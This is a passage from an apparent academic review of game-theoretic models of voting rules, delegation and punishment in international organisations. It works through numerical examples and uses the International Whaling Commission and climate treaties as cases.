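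The punishment is again grim trigger, so an opponent that breaks the rules loses ζu(Q) in every later period. This is the universal organisation's counterpart of ζw(Q), the average gain per period from cooperation. With f(k) defined as before,

ζu(Q) = p(a − x) · f(Q − 1) + Σ [(2p − 1)a − x] · f(k),

where the sum again runs from k = Q to k = N − 1. In the periods that the sum covers, the action goes ahead without this state's support, so the state pays x whichever side it is on.

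The opponent complies when the breach gains it no more than the future it gives up:

a + x ≤ δζu(Q)/(1 − δ).

Solving for δ gives the condition in Proposition A3:

δ ≥ (a + x)/(a + x + ζu(Q)).

The same threat deters supporters from carrying out an action after narrowly losing the vote. In the 20-state example, where a = 3 and θ = 11, a group of 11 supporters could contribute 1 unit each and gain 2 each, although the quota is 12. An outvoted opponent could gain 3.55 from a breach, so a threat strong enough to deter that opponent also deters these supporters. Proposition 3, the main result for universal organisations, therefore depends only on patience and needs no counterpart to the sincerity constraint, which keeps supporters honest in a coalition of the willing.

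For the running example at p = 0.5 and a quota of 3, the formula gives:

| Supporters among the other four | Probability | Average gain to this state | Contribution to ζu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3750 | 0.5 × (4 − 0.6) = 1.7 | 0.6375 |
| 3 | 0.2500 | −0.6 | −0.1500 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | −0.6 | −0.0375 |

The total is 0.45, and the threshold discount factor is 4.6/5.05, or 0.911. The five-state figures are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in Schneider and Slantchev's article.

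### Comparing the two arrangements

The coalition of the willing also produced a gain of 0.45 at this quota. Lemma A3 shows that the two arrangements give the same expected payoff whenever they use the same quota. The action goes ahead in the same periods at the same total cost, so total welfare is the same, and each state can expect an equal share. The arrangements differ only in when a state pays and how much it pays each time. In the universal organisation, it pays 0.6 whenever the organisation acts, which at p = 0.5 is half the time. In the coalition, it pays between 0.6 and 1 when the coalition acts, but only if it supports the action. Either way, it pays an average of 0.3 per period.

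However, a universal organisation makes a state pay in the periods when that state is most tempted to wreck the arrangement, so at the same quota it always needs a higher discount factor than a coalition does (Lemma A4). In this example, the threshold is 0.911 for a universal organisation and 0.899 for a coalition. At δ = 0.9, these five states could therefore run a coalition of the willing but not a universal organisation. Future cooperation is worth 4.05 to an opponent, which is enough to stop it from blocking to save 4 but not from withholding to save 4.6.

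With wider support, the quotas diverge. At p = 0.8, the coalition needs a quota of 4 to keep its supporters honest, while the universal organisation can stay at 3:

| At p = 0.8 | Coalition of the willing | Universal organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Best quota | 4 | 3 |
| Average payoff per period | 2.851 | 2.892 |
| Opponent's gain from a breach | 4 | 4.6 |
| Threshold discount factor | 0.684 | 0.709 |

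The universal organisation yields a slightly higher payoff than the coalition because it also acts when exactly three states are supporters, which happens in about a fifth of periods. But it requires the states to be more patient. At δ = 0.7, only the coalition would hold. At δ = 0.75, both would, and the states would do better with the universal organisation.

Could the larger payoff ever make the universal organisation easier to sustain? It would have to outweigh the larger temptation. Comparing the two thresholds shows that this happens when

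ζu/ζw > 1 + x/a,

where each gain is the one at that arrangement's own best quota. In the five-state example, the universal organisation's gain would have to be more than 15 per cent larger than the coalition's. At p = 0.8 it is only 2 per cent larger, and the lead never exceeds about 12 per cent at any p, so the coalition is always easier to sustain.

With 20 states, hiding is a bigger problem and the coalition gives up more to prevent it. The universal organisation needs a lead of about 18 per cent, and at p = 0.8 it has one of 26 per cent. Applying the formulas to Schneider and Slantchev's values gives these thresholds:

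| Probability that a state is a supporter | Coalition's quota | Coalition's threshold | Universal threshold (quota 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| 0.72 | 14 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| 0.73 | 15 | 0.814 | 0.806 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 0.751 | 0.739 |

The ranking reverses between 0.72 and 0.73. The coalition has to raise its quota from 14 to 15, which makes cooperation less valuable and therefore a breach more tempting. Its threshold rises even though more states are likely to support the action. The universal organisation's quota stays the same, and its threshold continues to fall.

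Schneider and Slantchev conclude that neither arrangement is clearly better. Their graph for 20 states also shows how patient members must be. The discount factor must be close to 1 when p is about 0.4, and above 0.8 until p reaches 0.75 (recalculating from the formulas gives about 0.74). If each state values a year at 0.95 of the year before, a universal organisation of 20 states would have to make a decision at least every five months to hold together at p = 0.5. At p = 0.8, it could wait nearly six years between decisions. Frequent decisions on questions that divide the members differently each time are easier to imagine in the European Union than in a body that deals with a single subject.

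### The whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission deals only with whaling. Under its founding treaty, the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, each member has one vote, and three-quarters of those voting can change the rules on which whales members may hunt, where and in what numbers. On 23 July 1982, the commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, to begin in 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, 25 members voted for it, seven voted against and five abstained, so it passed with one vote more than the 24 it needed. A large majority had imposed a costly restraint on a minority that still had whaling fleets, so at first sight the commission acted as a universal organisation does.

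But the treaty also lets an outvoted member opt out. A government that objects within a set period, at first 90 days, is not bound by the new rule unless it withdraws its objection. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Iceland did not, but it left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a belated objection, and resumed whaling in 2006. In the model, an outvoted opponent must either pay or break the rules. Norway instead went on whaling lawfully, so its conduct does not show whether the threat of ending cooperation would have restrained it. Schneider and Slantchev describe the commission's members as committing themselves to majority decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the right to object.

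The moratorium also distributes costs differently from the model. A member with no whaling industry gives up nothing by accepting a ban, while a whaling nation may have to close its fleet. Most of the cost therefore falls on the opponents, rather than on supporters alone or on every member equally. This gives opponents more reason to resist than an equal share would. It also means that supporters' compliance doesn't show how much they value the future, because a state with no whaling fleet will comply however little it cares about the future.

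The moratorium is also less fragile than the collective action in the model, which fails if a single member does not contribute. Norway's whaling did not stop other countries from leaving whales alone, and their restraint kept most of its benefit. A ban of this kind can survive a few holdouts, as long as they do not hunt enough to undo what the others achieve.

Members' votes also do not show clearly what they want. In the model, a universal organisation gets honest votes because a state would gain nothing from a false one. Antigua and Barbuda has never hunted whales commercially, yet it has long campaigned to lift the moratorium. *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from the conservation group OceanCare, reports that the country's commissioner was asked in 2024 whether it had a deal with Japan. He pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support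 over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" This does not prove that the money bought votes, since donors also tend to help countries that already agree with them. But if aid can depend on a vote, charging every member equally is not enough to make votes sincere.

### Japan's long stay and its exit

Japan soon gave up its exemption by withdrawing its objection, after the United States threatened to bar Japanese boats from American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. This is good evidence that a threat can change a government's position on whaling, but it gives the model little support, because the United States acted alone and threatened Japan's access to fishing rather than future cooperation in the commission.

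After that, Japan relied on another exception in the treaty, which lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales for scientific research and decide how many they may kill. Japan took 17,637 whales under such permits between 1987 and 2019. In 2014, in a case Australia had brought, the International Court of Justice ruled that the scientific aims of Japan's Antarctic programme did not justify so large a catch. Japan announced a new Antarctic programme the following year.

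Japan also kept trying to change the rules. The commission rejected its proposals for limited coastal whaling in 2005, 2006, 2012 and 2014. In 2018, Japan proposed a package of reforms that would have reopened commercial whaling for abundant stocks. The package needed three-quarters of the vote but lost by 41 votes to 27, according to Earth Island Institute's *ECO IWC Rejects Japan's Push for Commercial Whaling*. Japan gave notice that December that it would leave. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it planned to resume commercial whaling the next day. In a statement to the commission's scientific committee, Japan blamed members that insisted on "zero tolerance to whaling" and said the vote had shown that states with different views could not coexist in the commission.

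The model can account for this departure only because the case violates its assumption that states change sides. Japan had been on the losing side of the same question since 1982. Suppose one of the five states in the running example opposes every action, while each of the others is a supporter with probability 0.8. At a quota of 3, the others would outvote it in 82 per cent of periods, and it would lose 4.6 each time. Membership would leave it about 3.8 per period worse off than a complete collapse of cooperation, so it would leave whatever its discount factor.

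Japan may have left simply because its government wanted to whale and expected little more from negotiation. Its exit therefore does not show that it was too impatient, or that universal organisations are fragile when their members take turns at losing. It is harder to explain why Japan stayed for more than 30 years after the moratorium took effect. The research permits and the hope of overturning the ban probably did much to make membership tolerable.

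The other members did not respond to Japan's departure as grim trigger would predict. Leaving was not a breach, since the treaty allows it. But the treaty also allows any other member to follow within a month of learning that one is leaving, so a general collapse was legally possible. Instead, the commission had 89 members in 2018 and still had 89 in 2026. In 2024, it passed a resolution supporting the moratorium by 37 votes to 12, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Governments that wanted whales protected had little reason to abandon the ban because Japan had left.

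Japan also kept some restraints when it left. It said it would end its research catches, including those in the Antarctic, and hunt only in its own waters. It would take only species that the commission's scientists had assessed as abundant, with catch limits based on the commission's method. In *Resolution 2024-3* (2024), the commission objected that the limits set by the countries still whaling, both members and non-members, were less cautious than its own version of that method would allow. Still, some cooperation outlasted Japan's membership, whereas the punishment in the model ends all cooperation.

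It is uncertain how much the moratorium itself reduced whaling. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Between 1986 and August 2024, Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed more than 44,000, or a little over 1,100 a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024). Much of this fall may have had other causes. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) notes that commercial whaling was already declining by the 1970s because hunters had depleted the stocks and consumers' tastes had changed. Some countries had stopped before the ban. The commission cannot enforce its rules, and comparing catches before and after 1986 cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of having few whales left to catch.

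The moratorium stays in force until three-quarters of those voting agree to change it, a feature the model leaves out. In the model, every period starts afresh, and nothing happens unless enough states vote for it. With 68 votes cast, as in 2018, lifting the ban would take 51 votes and keeping it only 18. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which was not among the sponsors, withdrew it on the last day, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026). New protections need the same three-quarters majority, and a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed at that meeting by four votes, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. A high quota therefore makes a standing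 restraint hard to adopt, but once adopted it needs far less support to survive, at least among the states that remain members.

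## Voting rules and delegation when states are impatient

With p = 0.5, the five states of the running example need a discount factor of about 0.9 to enforce either a coalition of the willing or a universal organisation. If their discount factor is only 0.8, they can enforce neither. They can then look for a voting rule that requires less of an outvoted member, or delegate control of their resources before anyone knows who will be outvoted.

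### Unanimity when every state must take part

*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) studies actions that work only if every member takes part. One example is an economic union that raises its common tariff. If one member keeps the old tariff, imports can enter through that country, and the increase may achieve nothing.

Each of N states gains B if the action succeeds, and taking part costs L to a supporter and H to an opponent, where L < B < H. A state knows only its own cost. The states vote and then decide separately whether to take part. With S supporters, the action raises total welfare when NB ≥ SL + (N − S)H, so the socially optimal quota is

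q* = ⌈N(H − B)/(H − L)⌉.

Take five states with B = 3, L = 1 and H = 5. A supporter gains 2 from the action, an opponent loses 2, and q* is 3. (The five-state figures in this section are arithmetic from the papers' formulas, not results that the papers report.)

If the vote goes against an opponent, it can avoid a loss of H − B by staying out, which makes the action fail. Write U(q) for a state's average gain per period under quota q. As before, a breach ends cooperation for good, so the opponent takes part when

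H − B ≤ δU(q)/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (H − B)/(H − B + U(q)).

Unanimity needs no such condition. The action goes ahead only when every state is a supporter, and a supporter that stayed out would sink an action that it wants. With p = 0.5, the rules compare as follows:

| Quota | Average gain per period | Threshold discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.889 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.0625 | none |

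Raising the quota from 3 to 4 makes the rule harder to enforce, because an outvoted opponent still saves 2 by staying out but the cooperation it puts at risk is worth less. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best rule is either q* or unanimity, not a quota in between. They expect majority voting in organisations where member governments are stable or decisions are frequent. Impatient states can always use unanimity, but at p = 0.5 it gives them only a sixth of what majority voting would.

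Maggi and Morelli find that majority voting requires less patience when states' preferences are more closely correlated, because cooperation is worth more to states that are seldom on the losing side. In the five-state example, as the states come close to always agreeing, U(3) rises towards 1 and the threshold falls towards 0.667. But majority voting also becomes less useful, since states that nearly always agree rarely need to outvote one another.

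An organisation can also use different rules for different issues. The threat of ending cooperation is equally severe whatever the issue, but an outvoted state has more to gain from a breach when the stakes are high. Maggi and Morelli conclude that states with intermediate patience should decide sensitive issues unanimously and technical ones by majority. They point to the European Union, which required unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members but decided most other matters by majority.

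Suppose half of the five states' issues are technical, with a gain or loss of 1 for each state, and half are sensitive, with a gain or loss of 4. Majority voting on everything requires a discount factor of at least 0.895. If the states reserve unanimity for the sensitive issues, majority voting on the rest requires only 0.865. Reserving unanimity lowers the requirement only if the stakes differ enough, a condition that Maggi and Morelli do not state. With sensitive stakes of 2, the mixed system would require 0.889 and majority voting on everything only 0.877. Moving the sensitive issues to unanimity would then reduce the value of future cooperation so much that the threat of ending it would no longer make states comply with the technical decisions.

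Supporters could also compensate the states they outvote. This lowers the patience that majority voting requires but does not remove the problem. Supporters may refuse to pay once the action has taken place, or may vote no to receive compensation themselves. At very low discount factors, unanimity is still the best the states can do.

### When supporters can act without the rest

In Schneider and Slantchev's voting model, impatient states can also use a unanimity rule. Unanimous supporters have no reason to cheat one another, and at p = 0.5 the rule gives each state in the running example an average payoff of 1.106 per period, compared with 1 without cooperation. Schneider and Slantchev still reject unanimity as the fallback for impatient states.

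One of their objections to unanimity is that it misses too many opportunities to act. With p = 0.5, the action is worth taking in half of all periods, but all five states support it in only one period in 32. This objection also applies to Maggi and Morelli's model, where unanimity is only the best of several poor options.

Their other reason is that supporters might ignore a failed vote. Suppose four states vote yes and one votes no. In Maggi and Morelli's model, the four then have no reason to act, because they cannot succeed without the fifth. In Schneider and Slantchev's model, the four together have 4 units and the action requires 3. If they spend everything, they win even if the opponent spends its whole unit against them, and each ends the period with 4 rather than 1. The threat of ending cooperation could deter them only if they were patient.

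No single supporter could do this, so unanimity is still a Nash equilibrium. Schneider and Slantchev also require that no group can gain by departing together. This stricter standard seems reasonable here, since the supporters have just learned from the vote who their allies are.

The disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about a state that stays out. In Maggi and Morelli's main model, any state can stop the action by staying out. They also consider actions that can succeed without everyone, and find that impatient states should then let the yes voters go ahead alone if there are enough of them. But they assume that a state that stays out neither gains nor loses, which was arguably true of Britain when it kept out of the euro. In Schneider and Slantchev's model, opponents suffer from the action whether or not they take part, as the United States did in the dispute over genetically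 modified crops.

Impatience can even favour a lower quota if a winning vote is enough to carry out the decision and outvoted members cannot obstruct it, as Macé and Treibich (2023) assume in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*. In their model, repeated interaction gives members a reason to vote for reforms that hurt them a little and help others a lot.

They illustrate this with a committee of three. A type A reform gives one member 5, another 1 and the third −3. A type B reform gives one member 5 and the other two −1 each. Both types bring an average gain of 1 per member, so the committee would do best to pass every reform. If it votes only once, it passes nothing under unanimity and only type A under simple majority.

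Now suppose the committee votes repeatedly and nine in ten reforms are of type A. Under unanimity, it can pass every reform if the member who loses 3 would rather accept that loss than see cooperation end. This requires −3(1 − δ) + δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 0.75. Under simple majority, the committee needs extra votes only for type B, from members who lose just 1. But if cooperation ended, simple majority would still pass the type A reforms, which are worth 0.9 per period. Because a breakdown would reduce the payoff by only 0.1 per period, the condition becomes −(1 − δ) + δ ≥ 0.9δ, or δ ≥ 0.909. At δ = 0.8, the committee gets 1 per period under unanimity and only 0.9 under simple majority.

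In a simplified model of larger committees, Macé and Treibich find that simple majority is best when members are impatient. At intermediate discount factors, a supermajority is best, and if preferences are not too diverse, unanimity beats every other rule over some range. At high discount factors, several rules do equally well.

Impatience thus leads to unanimity in Maggi and Morelli's model and to simple majority in Macé and Treibich's. Macé and Treibich's result suits a body whose decisions take effect without the members' help. Maggi and Morelli's better fits a cap that each government has to carry out at home and that fails if one of them refuses. Macé and Treibich assume that members can see how much each reform matters to the others, although they report that a little uncertainty about this would not overturn their results.

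### Partial action and unequal votes

*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) still assumes that every state must take part, but it allows states to differ in what they gain or lose and to carry out only part of an action, such as a smaller cut in emissions.

Partial action helps even when states are equal. In the earlier example of five states with B = 3, L = 1 and H = 5, the states cannot enforce a quota of 3 at δ = 0.8. But they could carry out a third of the action when three or four of them support it, and all of it when all five do. An outvoted opponent would then lose 0.67 rather than 2, and future cooperation would be worth just enough to make it comply. The average gain would be 0.167 per period, compared with 0.0625 under unanimity.

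Caro-Burnett proves that some compromise of this kind beats unanimity at any discount factor above zero, but the improvement can be very small. At δ = 0.5, the five states could carry out less than 4 per cent of the action when they disagreed. If the action is all or nothing, unanimity is again the best rule for sufficiently impatient states.

When states are unequal, they can give some votes more weight than others. Patient states can keep the weights fixed, giving more to a state that has more at stake or whose welfare the organisation's designers value more. If the states are less patient, the best weights change from one decision to the next. A state gets more weight when it would otherwise refuse to take part, so the others are less likely to act against its wishes, or do less when they act.

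Caro-Burnett uses this result to explain the United Nations Security Council, assuming that the five permanent members designed the organisation for their own benefit but needed everyone else to participate. A permanent member should have a veto if its loss from an unwelcome action would exceed what the other four could gain. The remaining states get only enough influence to keep them in the organisation, and rotating seats are one way to provide it. Under some further conditions on payoffs, one council that produces the best outcome matches the real one, with five permanent members, ten rotating members and a requirement of nine votes.

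The model is consistent with ten rotating seats but does not predict that number, because councils of many other sizes would produce the same outcome. It also assumes that the rotating members are chosen after their views on the issue are known, so that the council will vote as planned. Real members serve for two years and vote on whatever comes up. Caro-Burnett replies that governments may learn one another's views informally before the election, but this is easier to believe for a single issue than for every issue that arises over two years.

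The model offers a plausible reason why some states sit on the council more often than others. In a numerical example with six states and δ = 0.83, states that would lose 5 from an unwelcome action hold a rotating seat about 76 per cent of the time when the permanent member does not use its veto, compared with about 49 per cent for those that would lose 3. Caro-Burnett notes that Japan, India and Brazil have served unusually often, but does not test whether they would have been the most tempted to leave.

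### Paying an agent in advance

Schneider and Slantchev's solution for impatient states is to hire an agent. In their agent-implementing organisation, each state pays a fixed contribution before it learns whether it will support the action, and votes once it knows. If the vote meets the quota, the agent spends the money on the action. Otherwise, it returns everything except its fee. The states can still use whatever they have left to support or oppose the action.

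The agent's only task is to hold the money and follow the vote, so it doesn't need the expertise that political scientists usually use to explain delegation. By the time a state discovers that it is an opponent, it has already given up most of what it could have used to resist.

The contribution has to be large enough to defeat whatever opposition remains. Let φ be the fee that each state pays and x₀ its total contribution, including the fee. If the vote just meets the quota Q, there are N − Q opponents with 1 − x₀ left each. The agent has N(x₀ − φ) to spend, so the action succeeds against full resistance when

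N(x₀ − φ) − (N − Q)(1 − x₀) = θ.

Solving for x₀ gives the no-blocking contribution:

x₀ = [N(1 + φ) − Q + θ]/(2N − Q).

In the running example, with N = 5, θ = 3, a quota of 3 and a fee of 0.05, each state pays 5.25/7 = 0.75. The agent keeps 0.25 in fees and has 3.5 to spend. Two opponents would have 0.25 each, so together they could reduce the lead only to 3, which is just enough for the action to succeed.

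The states must also respect a vote that fails. The agent then returns 0.70 to each of them, which leaves each with 0.95, and disappointed supporters might use this money to go ahead anyway. The largest such group has Q − 1 members, so the quota must satisfy

(1 − φ)(Q − 1) < θ.

The no-imposition limit makes 4 the highest permissible quota. With a quota of 3, the two supporters have 1.9 units, too few to carry out the action. With a quota of 4, three supporters have 2.85, which is still too few. With a quota of 5, four supporters would have 3.8 and could impose the action.

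Proposition 4 shows that any quota within this limit gives a single-period equilibrium in which states vote honestly. A supporter that voted no would only make the action less likely, since it has already paid and cannot save money by hiding its support. An opponent that voted yes would only make the action more likely, and could not block the action afterwards.

A state must still be willing to pay. Schneider and Slantchev assume that if any state pays too little, the agent returns the contributions and the states go on without it. A state in the running example therefore chooses between its average payoff with the agent and a payoff of 1 without cooperation. With p = 0.5, the action takes place half the time and brings each state an average of 0.75 per period before costs. Each state pays the agent 0.70 for the action in half of all periods, or 0.35 on average, plus a fee of 0.05 in every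 period. Its average payoff is 1 + 0.75 − 0.35 − 0.05 = 1.35, so it pays because this is more than 1.

Proposition 6 extends this to repeated play. Since the states have an equilibrium within each period, they can repeat it whatever happened before. They make no threats about the future, so the result holds for any discount factor, and even a government that cared only about the present period would contribute.

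| Arrangement at p = 0.5 | Average payoff per period | Threshold discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 1 | none |
| Unanimity without an agent | 1.106 | none |
| Agent, quota of 3 | 1.35 | none |
| Coalition of the willing, quota of 3 | 1.45 | 0.899 |
| Universal organisation, quota of 3 | 1.45 | 0.911 |

Each state is 0.10 worse off per period with the agent than under enforced cooperation. Half of this loss is the agent's fee. The other half comes from spending 3.5 units on an action that costs 3, because the extra 0.5 is needed to discourage the opponents.

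A higher quota reduces the extra spending because it leaves fewer possible opponents, but it also means the agent acts less often. At p = 0.5, a quota of 4 would lower the contribution to 0.708 and the payoff to 1.327, so 3 is better. At p = 0.8, the states meet the higher quota more often, and 4 becomes slightly better, with a payoff of 2.758. The best quota rises with support, as in a coalition of the willing, but here it rises to reduce spending rather than to keep supporters honest.

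Schneider and Slantchev show in Proposition 5 that if support is likely enough, states would rather delegate to an agent than not cooperate, even at the highest fee they can afford. In the running example, this is already true at p = 0.5, where the highest affordable fee is just under 0.4.

But beating no cooperation is a low standard, because states could also use unanimity without an agent. At p = 0.5, unanimity gives a higher payoff than the agent once the fee exceeds about a third of each state's resources. When support is almost certain (p = 0.99), unanimity gives more even with a fee of 0.05, at 4.233 compared with 4.212 for the agent. The case for an expensive agent therefore depends on Schneider and Slantchev's argument that supporters would not respect a unanimity rule.

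### What the agent cannot solve

The states contribute because they do not know whether they will support or oppose the action. If one of the five knew that it would oppose the action, and each of the others had an even chance of supporting it, that state's average payoff with the agent would be −0.52. It would refuse to pay, the agent would return the others' money, and the scheme would collapse. Delegation therefore removes the need for patience, but it would not make a permanent opponent willing to contribute, such as Japan in the case of a whaling ban.

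The rule that one refusal ends the scheme also matters. In the running example, the other four states could not continue alone, because their 4 units are not enough to pay the agent and be sure of overcoming a fifth state that had kept its whole unit. In a larger group, the others might be able to continue. With 20 states, a cost of 11 and a quota of 12, the remaining 19 could raise enough by contributing about 0.73 each instead of about 0.68, if the fee were low. A state might then stay out in the hope of benefiting for free, depending on how much it valued its vote.

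The no-blocking contribution works only if opponents have no other resources. In the running example, the agent's margin over the cost is 0.5, so a single opponent that found more than that, perhaps from savings, could stop the action. Governments with large reserves would have to contribute much more than in the model, or the agent would need some other protection.

Schneider and Slantchev assume that the agent does not care whether the action happens and cannot take the states' money for itself. They treat losses from poor supervision as part of the fee, which covers an agent that wastes a predictable amount but not one that ignores the vote.

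Suppose the agent favours the action and spends the 3.5 units even though only two states voted yes. The three opponents have 0.75 left between them, which is just enough to stop the action. But if the two supporters add their remaining 0.5, the action goes ahead despite the failed vote. An agent that opposes the action could do as much harm by refusing to act after a successful vote, because the supporters would no longer have enough money to act without the agent.

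An agent that could steal the money would be even harder to control. It holds 3.5 units each period and earns a fee of 0.25. If the states can only dismiss it, it stays honest only if its future fees are worth at least 3.5, which requires a discount factor of 3.5/3.75, or 0.933. The agent would therefore have to be more patient than the states would need to be to cooperate without it. Doubling the fee would lower the agent's threshold to 0.873 and the states' average payoff to 1.307. Schneider and Slantchev acknowledge that disciplining an agent this way would make the future matter again.

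Delegation can still help, because the patience now has to come from the agent rather than from the governments, and a permanent organisation may look further ahead than a government facing an election. The states could also limit what the agent can do, for example by requiring several officials to approve each payment. But cooperation no longer depends on the discount factor only if something other than the agent's concern for its own future keeps the agent honest.

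Schneider and Slantchev acknowledge that the real organisations they mention fit the model only loosely. Members of the International Monetary Fund vote on a bailout and the Executive Board then carries it out, but member governments choose the Board's directors, so it is hardly neutral. Multilateral aid is a better example. Schneider and Slantchev argue that the World Bank's staff are no more expert than those of national aid agencies, that aid institutions seldom coerce their members, and that political changes at home shorten governments' horizons. If neither expertise nor coercion explains why governments pay into these institutions, perhaps the advance commitment does. But this is an argument by elimination, and governments may have other reasons to contribute, such as sharing costs or gaining influence over the recipients.

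States can also combine the two approaches by paying part of the cost before the vote and the rest afterward, under the threat of ending cooperation. Schneider and Slantchev suggest that this would require less patience because the later payments would be smaller. In the running example, if each state paid half of its 0.6 in advance, an outvoted opponent would gain 4.3 from a breach instead of 4.6, and ignoring the fee, the threshold would fall only from 0.911 to 0.905. Most of the temptation to breach comes from the harm the action does to the opponent, which paying early does not reduce.

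Bailouts and aid are well suited to delegation because governments can hand over the money in advance. A decision not to burn coal next year can't be transferred this way, so to delegate a restraint, states would have to give up something they need in order to break it.

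## Making the threat of punishment credible

Where states cannot delegate a restraint, they have to rely on threats. Grim trigger harms the states that carry it out as well as the state that provoked it. In the running example, with p = 0.5 and a quota of 3, all five states lose 0.45 per period forever.

No state can escape that loss by resuming cooperation alone, but all five governments can gain by meeting, forgiving the breach and starting again. A state that expects this has little to fear from breaking the rules. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that the theory of repeated games has to allow for such a meeting. He calls it arbitrary that the usual version lets states begin cooperating only once, at the start of the game.

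A punishment is renegotiation-proof if the states would not all prefer to cancel it when it is due. The concept comes from Farrell and Maskin, who show that in most games it rules out some outcomes that ordinary equilibrium analysis allows. The weak form requires only that the states would not all prefer to return to the original cooperation. The strong form also requires that they would not all prefer any other arrangement that meets the weak form.

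### A punishment that some states prefer

A punishment can pass the weak test if some of the states that carry it out do better while it lasts. A game simpler than the voting model shows how. In each period, each of N states chooses whether to restrain itself. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by c and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by b. A state would not restrain itself for its own benefit alone, because b is less than c, but all states gain if they all restrain themselves, because Nb is more than c.

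With ten states, b = 1 and c = 3.5, each state gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 if all restrain and 0 if none does. A lone violator saves 3.5 but loses the 1 its own restraint would have brought it, so it gains 2.5, or c − b in general.

Now replace grim trigger with a single period of penance. In the period after a breach, the violator restrains itself while m of the other states suspend their restraint. The violator loses b for each of them, so a breach does not pay if

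δbm ≥ c − b.

The same condition makes the violator willing to do penance. If it refuses, it saves another c − b but must do penance in the next period instead.

Each punishing state saves c by suspending its restraint and loses bm because m states have suspended theirs. It therefore prefers punishing to an immediate return to full restraint if

m ≤ c/b.

With these numbers, at most three states can punish willingly, and three are enough to deter a breach if 3δ ≥ 2.5, that is, if δ is at least 0.833. Neither condition contains N, so three punishers could protect an agreement among ten states or among 200. But if every state except the violator has to punish, m is N − 1, and N can be no larger than 1 + c/b. That is 4.5 here, so at most four states could cooperate. (These conditions and figures are arithmetic from the payoffs, as are the other worked numbers in this section unless a source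 is given for them.)

With ten states and three punishers, the period of penance looks like this:

| State | Payoff under full restraint | Payoff during penance | Would it cancel the penance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The violator | 6.5 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Each of the 3 punishers | 6.5 | 7 | No |
| Each of the 6 bystanders | 6.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

The six bystanders lose as much as the violator, although they have done nothing wrong. Economists who study climate treaties disagree about how many states such a treaty can keep as members, in large part because they disagree about whether the bystanders can stop the punishment.

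### Four states or two hundred

Barrett's paper, which appeared in its final form as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), gives the pessimistic answer. His game is slightly more general, because a state that restrains itself may benefit more from the others' restraint than one that does not. If a restraining state gets d from each restraint and any other state gets b, full cooperation can survive renegotiation only when

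N ≤ (b + c)/d.

With b = d = 1 and c = 3.5, this gives a limit of 4.5, which matches the arithmetic above. Barrett assumes that states hardly discount the future, so greater patience would not raise the limit.

The strategy behind the limit is called Getting-Even. A state suspends its restraint only while it has breached less often than some other state. If one state cheats for 20 periods, it must restrain itself alone for 20 periods before the others resume. Under the better-known tit-for-tat, the others would resume as soon as the violator did.

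Barrett's limit on the number of cooperating states is highest when they gain least from cooperation. If b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 states can sustain full cooperation, but each gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of 1. At c = 3.5, each of the 150 would gain 146.5 from full cooperation, but no more than four states could sustain an agreement. States that would gain a great deal from cooperation cannot credibly threaten to suspend it, because they are too eager to restore it.

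He applies this to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Nearly every country has joined it. In his account, each industrial country stood to gain so much from a ban that it would have banned the chemicals even if no other country had, so cooperating added little. If he is right, the treaty's success is a poor guide to whether a similar one could work for the climate.

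Barrett considered limiting the number of punishers but rejected it because the bystanders would want to cancel the punishment. He requires that no state other than the violator prefer a return to full restraint. Allowing these states to compensate one another does not help. In the ten-state example, the three punishers gain 0.5 each from the penance and the six bystanders lose 3 each, so together the nine are 16.5 worse off than if they left the breach unpunished.

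Froyn and Hovi reached the opposite conclusion in 2008. According to *International environmental agreements with the formation of multiple coalitions*, which reviews this literature, they can sustain an agreement that includes every country by restricting how many countries may punish. They use the weak test, under which a punishment survives unless everyone would gain by cancelling it. In the ten-state example, the punishment survives because the three punishers would not gain by cancelling it.

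The two sides accept the same payoffs but disagree about whose consent is needed to cancel a punishment. Barrett's requirement looks too strict if states cannot pay one another, since the bystanders cannot resume restraint on the punishers' behalf, and a punisher that gets 7 from the penance and 6.5 from calling it off has no reason to stop. If states can pay one another, however, his objection is serious. The bystanders could offer each punisher 0.6 to call off the penance, paying 1.8 in total to save 18. An agreement that relies on a few punishers therefore also needs some way to stop the other members from buying them off.

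Payments can also make a punishment credible. Baliga and Evans (2000) prove in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* that if states are patient enough and have enough wealth to transfer, an arrangement exists that passes even the strong test. This is plausible because a violator's fine goes to other states, which would lose money by cancelling it.

States that punish do better than they would under full restraint, so every state would like to be one of them. The agreement therefore has to specify in advance which states will punish.

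### Fewer members or weaker limits

A treaty can avoid Barrett's limit by requiring less of its members. According to the review, Barrett proposed such a design in 2002, the "consensus treaty", in which every country takes part but cuts its emissions by less than would be best for the group. Smaller cuts make the punishment easier to carry out because the punishing states lose less by suspending their own cuts.

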